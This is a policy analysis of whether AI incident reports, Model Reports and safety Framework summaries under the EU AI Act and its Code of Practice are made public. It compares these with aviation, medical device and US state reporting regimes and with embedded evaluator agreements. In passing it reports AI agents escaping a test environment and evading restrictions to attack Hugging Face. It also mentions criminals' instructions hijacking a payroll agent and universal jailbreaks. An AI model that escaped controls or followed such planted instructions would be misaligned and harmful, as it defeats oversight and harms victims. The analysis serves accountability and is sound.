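Under Measure 10.2, signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and of any updates, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material that would make their safeguards less effective, as well as sensitive commercial information. A signatory doesn't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that the Code treats as no riskier than an established safe one. It can skip the Framework summary only if all its models meet that test.

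The necessity condition could make the commitment very weak. The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company judges first. It could argue that a public summary would add nothing to safety because the AI Office already has the full document. The AI Office could reply that outside researchers sometimes find faults that a company and its regulator have missed, and that Signatories accept in a recital that it is important to involve academics and civil society in understanding a model's effects. The AI Office has the better case, because the company's reading would mean that Measure 10.2 almost never requires anything.

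Measure 10.2 sets no deadline for publication and does not require companies to mark what they have removed. But in a case that may lead to a fine, the European Commission can require a short non-confidential description of each redacted passage.

Measure 10.2 does not mention incident reports. An incident could still appear in a published summary if the company had to update its Model Report because of it, since the measure covers updates. But under Commitment 7, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the updated report could address the payroll attack just by citing the confidential incident report, and the summary could leave the attack out.

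### How much a summary can leave out

The minimum content of a published summary is far below what the Code requires in the full Model Report.

| Subject | Full Model Report | Minimum for the published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | All results relevant to systemic risk, with the methods, the scoring and any comparison with human performance | A high-level description of the risk assessment results |
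| Examples of the model's behaviour | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks | None |
| Safety measures | Every measure, how it meets the Code's requirements, and its limitations | A high-level description |
| Security measures | The company's security goal, every measure and how the measures achieve the goal | A high-level description |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, and the access and resources they received | None |
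| Future development | The techniques planned for the next six months, and how later models may differ | None |

Suppose a company tests whether a model can break into a simulated bank. The AI Office would learn how often the model succeeded, how the testers tried to draw out its full abilities, and the results of any comparison with human hackers. The Office could also read at least five randomly chosen attempts and judge whether the company described them fairly. In the public summary, the company might write only that it found the risk acceptable with its safeguards in place. Readers could not check this conclusion, although an outside evaluator might publish its own findings if its contract allowed.

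Published summaries of Model Reports are hard to identify because the Code prescribes no title or format for them. Companies may regard the "system cards" they release with new models, which describe tests and safeguards, as these summaries.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its full Framework, is a clearer example. The Code sets no minimum for a Framework summary, so the account of how staff handle an incident is more than the Code requires. But the summary leaves out who decides whether to report. The AI Office may find a better answer in the full version, which has to allocate responsibility for responding to incidents.

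The full Framework must also include the company's estimates of when a future model will exceed the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and describe whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over the decision to go ahead with a model. Measure 10.2 does not list either subject among the required contents of the public summary, and a company could plausibly describe its timeline as commercially sensitive.

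### Asking the Commission for a report

Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents that EU institutions hold, including documents written by companies. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the regulation covers the incident reports the office receives. A journalist could ask, without giving a reason, for all serious incident reports that OpenAI submitted between July and September 2026. If the Commission refuses, the journalist can ask it to reconsider through a "confirmatory application". After a second refusal, the journalist can go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU institutions but cannot overrule them.

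The Commission can refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Some other exceptions, including the one for public security, apply regardless of the public interest in disclosure. The Commission could use the public security exception to withhold the technical details of a cyberattack. It should still release any part of a document that no exception covers.

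The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) describes the closest precedent, which concerns X, the platform formerly called Twitter. In September 2023 a journalist asked for the risk assessment that X had given the Commission under the Digital Services Act. The Commission refused in November, citing commercial interests, and opened an investigation into X the next month. When it rejected the journalist's second application in June 2024, it also relied on the exception for investigations. The Commission applied a "general presumption", which lets an institution treat a whole category of documents as confidential, and did not examine the report passage by passage.

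The Ombudsman found this to be maladministration and recommended that the Commission assess the report individually. The Commission rejected the recommendation. When the Ombudsman closed the case in May 2026, more than two and a half years after the original request, the journalist had obtained nothing from the Commission. X had published a redacted version of the report in November 2024, as the Digital Services Act required.

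Someone asking for an AI incident report would have a weaker case than that journalist. The Ombudsman argued mainly that platforms must publish their risk assessments, so they cannot expect everything in them to stay secret, but no one has to publish an incident report. This argument is somewhat stronger for Model Reports and Frameworks, because Signatories know that a summary may become public.

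The European Commission defended the refusal by comparing its investigations of platforms with competition cases, where it has similar powers, including the power to inspect a company's premises. The comparison is less convincing for AI models because Articles 91 to 93 don't let the Commission inspect model providers' premises. But in both competition and AI cases it can request information and impose fines, and access to the file is strictly limited. The Commission would probably apply the same presumption to an AI incident report, at least once it had opened formal proceedings. A request made before then would have a slightly better chance, though the Commission might still argue that the report became part of a compliance file when it arrived, as it did with X's risk assessment.

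Answers to formal requests would probably stay confidential too. In November 2025 the Commission refused to release TikTok's answers to questions about the 2024 presidential election in Romania, again relying on a general presumption. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into that decision in January 2026 with a letter titled *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the October requests are very similar documents to TikTok's answers.

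### Showing an overriding public interest

An applicant can still obtain a document if a public interest outweighs the harm from disclosure. The European Commission, citing judgments of the General Court, requires the applicant to identify that interest and show precisely how releasing the particular document would serve it. General appeals to transparency are not enough. In the X case, the Commission classed the wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance, or to understand its risks, as a private interest.

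The European Ombudsman disagreed, arguing that platforms can enable serious violations of fundamental rights and that the rapid development of AI tools adds to the public interest in timely information about such risks. Her argument is more persuasive than the Commission's, because a risk to millions of people is hard to describe as a private matter. But only a court could force the Commission to change its approach.

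*X's DSA risk assessment*, a request on the website AsktheEU, compares the document with a health inspector's report on a restaurant. That comparison is probably too general for the Commission's test. A Belgian hospital that used the dosing assistant from the invented fatal case could explain more specifically that it needed the root cause analysis to find out whether its own patients were at risk. The AI Office might still prefer to send the hospital a warning, since a document released under Regulation 1049/2001 is in effect available to everyone.

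No request for an AI incident report or a Model Report appears to be public, nor does any decision on one. People have used the regulation to request other AI documents. Carvalho asked the AI Office which civil society groups had taken part in drafting the Code, citing the normal reply deadline of 15 working days. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) concerns a nongovernmental organisation's request for documents about the proposed AI Act. The Commission had identified 14 documents and withheld two completely, and it settled the case in November 2024. Neither example tests the protection Article 78 gives to incident reports.

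Even an unsuccessful request could reveal when a report was filed. The Commission has sometimes disclosed whether a report exists, as it did to Euractiv about RubyGems, but according to The Next Web it withheld the filing date of the report it confirmed in September. In the X case, the Commission withheld the risk assessment but gave its registration number and the date X submitted it. If it did the same for OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, the refusal would show whether OpenAI had met the five-day deadline.

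## The reasons for confidentiality and the case for publication

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company does not make everything about its safety work public. Malicious actors could use some of the information, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The document is about why Anthropic lets outsiders inspect its work and does not discuss incident reports, but both reasons for secrecy apply to them too. These reasons justify withholding parts of a report. Only two others, the fear of lawsuits and the needs of an investigation, could justify withholding all of it.

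### What attackers, rivals and suspects could learn

If the AI Office published the instructions that worked on the payroll agent, other criminals could try them on the same model or a competitor's. Waiting until the provider has retrained the model doesn't fully solve this, because the retrained model may refuse those instructions but still follow a variation of them. The AI Office might therefore have to keep the working instructions secret for years, but that is no reason to withhold the rest of the report.

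The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggests how to separate the dangerous details from the rest. Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability only if attackers could soon do real harm with it, people widely agree that it is undesirable, and a specific technical fix exists. It tells the developer about these vulnerabilities before it tells the public. They include "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects. Transluce puts most of the problems it assesses in a separate category of behavioural flaws. Incident reports about cyberattacks will contain more sensitive material than Transluce's usual findings, but the same distinction would work for them.

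Publishing test questions can make them useless. Developers may train on them, deliberately or by collecting text from the web, and a later model may then score well only because it has seen the answers. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. The risk of spoiling tests is a better reason to keep Model Reports confidential than to keep incident reports confidential, because incident reports describe tests only when an incident happened during one. OpenAI could publicly explain how its agents got out in the Hugging Face attack without including the test questions or scoring rules.

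Trade secrets are most likely to appear in the root cause analysis. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents, warns that companies may under-report if they fear exposing intellectual property. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance, as an example, and the EU's aviation law, Regulation 376/2014, as a counterexample. That regulation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details. Removing a pilot's name is easier than removing a training method from an explanation of why training failed, so some root cause analyses would lose much of their content in editing. However, the harm to the victims and the date the company learned of it are not trade secrets.

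Publication could also disturb an investigation. If Dutch police are tracing the payroll criminals, even a one-line notice that the AI Office has received a report might alert the criminals. This can justify withholding the whole report, but only while the police are still looking. In a Commission case against the provider, publication would not warn the company, which already knows what it reported, but it might influence witnesses or make the Commission appear to have prejudged the case. These are fair concerns, but such a case can take years, so without a time limit the report could stay secret long after publication had stopped being a real risk.

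### Lawsuits, headlines and honest reports

The best argument for secrecy is that companies will write less if they expect journalists and claimants' lawyers to read their reports. The payroll agent's provider, for example, might leave out the ignored alert. The Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing would not stop an employee from suing or a newspaper from running a headline about the alert. A company might also decide that a borderline event was not serious enough to report, especially because the threshold is unclear. Even the existence of a report could prompt a lawsuit, so this argument, too, can justify keeping the whole document confidential.

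The most relevant evidence comes from other industries. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From earlier research they built a framework with seven dimensions:

- the policy goal;
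- who submits and receives reports;
- whether incidents concern safety, security or rights;
- how close an event came to causing harm;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who knows the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with a report.

The paper then uses the framework to classify existing systems and identify common practices. Its comparison is qualitative and does not include a full cost-benefit analysis, so it can't show how many more reports a regulator would receive if it promised to keep them confidential.

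Wei and Heim's main finding is that a reporting system can aim to help an industry learn from its failures or to hold companies responsible for them, but seldom does both well. People who fear a fine will not volunteer information, so systems meant for learning tend to be voluntary and non-punitive. Compulsory reports usually go to a regulator that can punish the company. Article 55 creates a compulsory system meant to hold companies responsible. Wei and Heim found that some compulsory systems are open and others are confidential, so other industries' practice does not show clearly whether the EU should keep its reports confidential.

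They also found good evidence that people worry about liability. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not order the release of their reports. The survey recorded individuals' intentions about lawsuits, so it does not show what companies do when a regulator publishes summaries. A legislature could bar the use of a report as evidence in court and still let the public read it. Firms also sometimes keep fewer records when they expect litigation, which is more worrying for the AI Office because it depends on companies' logs.

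#### A confidential system: aviation

The usual model for confidential reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent it more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, chose NASA to run it, and NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to these guarantees and to the FAA's early work with the industry. They note that it has revealed information unavailable elsewhere.

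Article 55 gives companies the confidentiality of the American aviation reporting system but not its other protections. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can fine companies, and it can use what they report. The American system also protects individuals who report voluntarily, whereas Article 55 requires companies to report. NASA publishes many of the American reports in a searchable database after removing the names, so outsiders can study what went wrong without knowing who reported it.

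A railway version of the system did much worse. The Federal Railroad Administration also hired NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part, and some of those later left because they found it ineffective. Confidentiality alone was not enough to persuade most companies to join. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models.

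#### A public system: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. By one estimate, cited by Wei and Heim, manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the agency's central database under these rules. The FDA publishes individual reports in an online database called MAUDE, after removing trade secrets and patients' identities. It warns that a report doesn't prove the device caused the harm, and that readers can't use the number of reports to calculate how often a device fails.

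The FDA's own exception shows the drawback of secrecy. For years the agency let some manufacturers send summaries of known problems to a separate database that the public could not see. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had been reported to this database since 2016. Doctors who searched the public records for surgical staplers, for example, would have seen only a small fraction of the malfunctions the FDA knew about. The agency ended the programme in 2019 and released the data.

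Medical device reporting is a closer match for Article 55 than pilots' voluntary reporting, because companies must report to a regulator that can penalise them. The FDA's experience suggests that a regulator can publish compulsory reports and still receive a large number of them. It doesn't show that manufacturers are as frank as they would be if their reports stayed private. A device report is also usually shorter and less revealing than a root cause analysis of an AI model, so publishing such an analysis in full would probably do more harm.

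### What publication would add

In July, Arnold and Llerena cited the public discussion of the Hugging Face attack as evidence for openness. Academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors examined the published facts and asked questions that a small regulator might have missed. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, asked how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, and how their safeguards differed from those in public products. The answers would affect how worried people should be, because agents that slipped through an obvious gap while under strong pressure to succeed would be less alarming than agents that broke out of a well-built environment with little encouragement.

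Outsiders can also be wrong about an incident. Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents had been after the test's answers, a view that METR revised after reading the internal records. The public facts in July could not settle the question, which is a reason to publish more detail, but the case also shows why a short anonymised summary is a poor substitute for an investigation.

Publication could help other companies fix the same weakness. Anthropic found its own cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. If OpenAI had reported the attack only to the AI Office, the Office could have warned Anthropic privately, but only if staff there had realised that Anthropic might have the same problem. A public account also reaches companies that the Office hasn't thought of, including small software firms that build on the models.

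The public also needs some information to judge the AI Office. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid asking for incident reports if they think the reports will reflect badly on them. Outsiders cannot currently tell how many reports the AI Office received in 2026, how many arrived late, or what it did about them. The AI Office could publish the first two figures each year without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

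*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that governments support independent incident databases and use them to check what companies report. Public databases already contain material for such a check. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three of them to compare with the risks that companies had disclosed to investors. However, the databases have gaps, and Wei and Heim found that they often lack the detail needed to learn from an incident. Officials could use them to look for incidents a provider had missed, but the public can check providers' reports against them only if the AI Office publishes some information about those reports.

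There is some evidence that publicity makes companies safer. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings, and another in which AI providers reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit exposed them. In both cases, companies could expect outsiders to compare them with their competitors. Anonymous incident summaries wouldn't allow that comparison, and the mines' routine safety records are easier to compare than rare AI failures.

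Reporting to a regulator can also change behaviour. In research that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The effect may come partly from publicity, because some attorneys general publish the notices they receive. When laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, some companies did not report thefts in which the intruders had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints fell by 13.1%. A clear definition of a serious incident might therefore achieve as much as publication and would be easier to agree on.

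The science of how AI systems might escape human control is young and has no settled methods for measuring the risk, so Cotra thinks it is too early to rely on auditors to verify that a company is safe. If the evidence stays private, outsiders have to trust a judgment they cannot examine, and they cannot develop better standards. The same applies to the AI Office. Even if its officials are excellent, when they decide confidentially that a company's root cause analysis was good enough, other researchers learn nothing about what a good one looks like.

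### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in the same way. According to Arnold and Llerena, three of the four categories require actual harm. The required harm ranges from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

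The fourth category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face attack met all these conditions. The agents had evaded restrictions, and the test wasn't designed to make them attack a real company, but it was unclear whether they had deceived OpenAI or how far the attack showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company may need to investigate before it can answer such questions, but the purpose of a reporting duty is to get that information to the government.

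The EU's threshold is lower in most respects. The fatal dose at the Belgian hospital, caused by a misplaced decimal point, would be a serious incident under the AI Act. It would probably not be reportable in California, because no one stole or lost control of the model and the death was not part of a catastrophe. The theft of 40,000 people's payroll records would not be reportable there either. One advantage of the American laws is that their deception category can cover a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

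Under SB 53 as enacted in 2025, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York allows 72 hours, and developers report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both states' deadlines are simpler than the Code's four, though a company would have to meet the shortest deadline that applied to it.

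Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary, so an American official could learn much less from a report that meets those requirements than the AI Office would from one that followed the Code.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The AI Act has no equivalent. Arnold and Llerena worry more about information that never leaves the agency that collected it. They criticise some state laws for restricting what officials can share from companies' assessments of internally used models, which could leave the findings with, in their example, "a state agency in Illinois".

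### Between secrecy and full publication

Delaying publication would address several of the objections. If the payroll provider filed its final report on 9 July 2027, the AI Office could wait until autumn to publish a one- or two-page summary of the harm, the model, the general cause and the repairs. By then the provider would have had time to fix its monitoring, and the police could have asked for a longer delay if they needed it. The summary could permanently omit the criminals' exact instructions.

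Companies already accept time limits on some secrets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes a contract that ends outside researchers' duty of confidentiality two years after OpenAI shares the information, except for trade secrets. Two years is too long to withhold a warning about a dangerous model, but it would be a reasonable maximum for keeping the details of an old incident confidential.

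*Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail. A public version would contain less than the version needed to reproduce a failure or decide a court case. The AI Office could do this with the Commission's existing template by marking some fields as public, such as the dates and the kind of harm. Providers could then write those fields for publication, so officials would not have to edit each report.

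Anonymised totals carry the least risk, but they are hard to produce because only a few companies make models with systemic risk. Readers could easily guess which one was behind "one incident involving stolen weights in June". According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, categories must be detailed enough to distinguish incidents but broad enough that a rare combination doesn't identify a particular incident. Yearly totals for the four harms in Article 3(49) would probably be safe to publish in most years, though combined reports would make them too low.

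Companies could also share reports with one another. Many industries have information sharing and analysis centres, where firms exchange warnings about cyberattacks, and the Signatory Taskforce could become a similar forum for AI. Wei and Heim note that competition law may complicate such sharing, so the companies would need clear rules on what they can discuss. Sharing reports this way would spread technical lessons quickly and keep them from most criminals. But it would not help victims find out what happened or enable the public to judge the companies or the AI Office.

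### What independent evaluators may publish

Another option is to let outsiders read confidential material and publish their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the report. Readers had to trust METR's judgment of what was important, but they didn't have to guess whether missing text would have changed the result.

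Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require that certain sensitive findings be redacted.

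METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks later, illustrates how this can work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Under this arrangement, METR was still able to publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

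OpenAI used to have much more control over what outside testers published. According to excerpts from its 2025 contracts, testers needed written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models were confidential. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published new principles for outside testing in September 2026. Under these principles, developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

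Two of the assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their terms in detail. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's account in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Agreement | What the company may have removed | What the evaluator can tell readers | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Certain sensitive findings; in the November review, any non-public information | In the November review, whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | Anthropic cannot veto a report |
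| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

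Apollo's protection for unfavourable findings is valuable because a company could otherwise call almost any embarrassing fact confidential. The rule on conversations is more restrictive. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, but OpenAI refused to confirm this and no document proved it, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

Employees may also find it hard to approach the assessors. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale group, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors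 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The relationships may deepen, but an assessor who needs the company's permission to speak to an employee would find it hard to uncover an incident the company has hidden.

Limits on access may matter more than redactions. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. A right to publish does little to help an evaluator that has not seen enough to reach a conclusion. Apollo can at least explain this problem publicly, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes that right as an essential part of the agreement.

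These evaluators also have a different job from the AI Office. They mostly study how models behave and how well safeguards work, and the published terms do not give them a general right to read a company's incident reports. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was closer to the AI Office's job, but OpenAI chose to invite METR and set the investigation's scope. An unreleased prototype played the main role in that attack, and Transluce could not publish its findings if it found similar behaviour in an internal-only model. It could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings.
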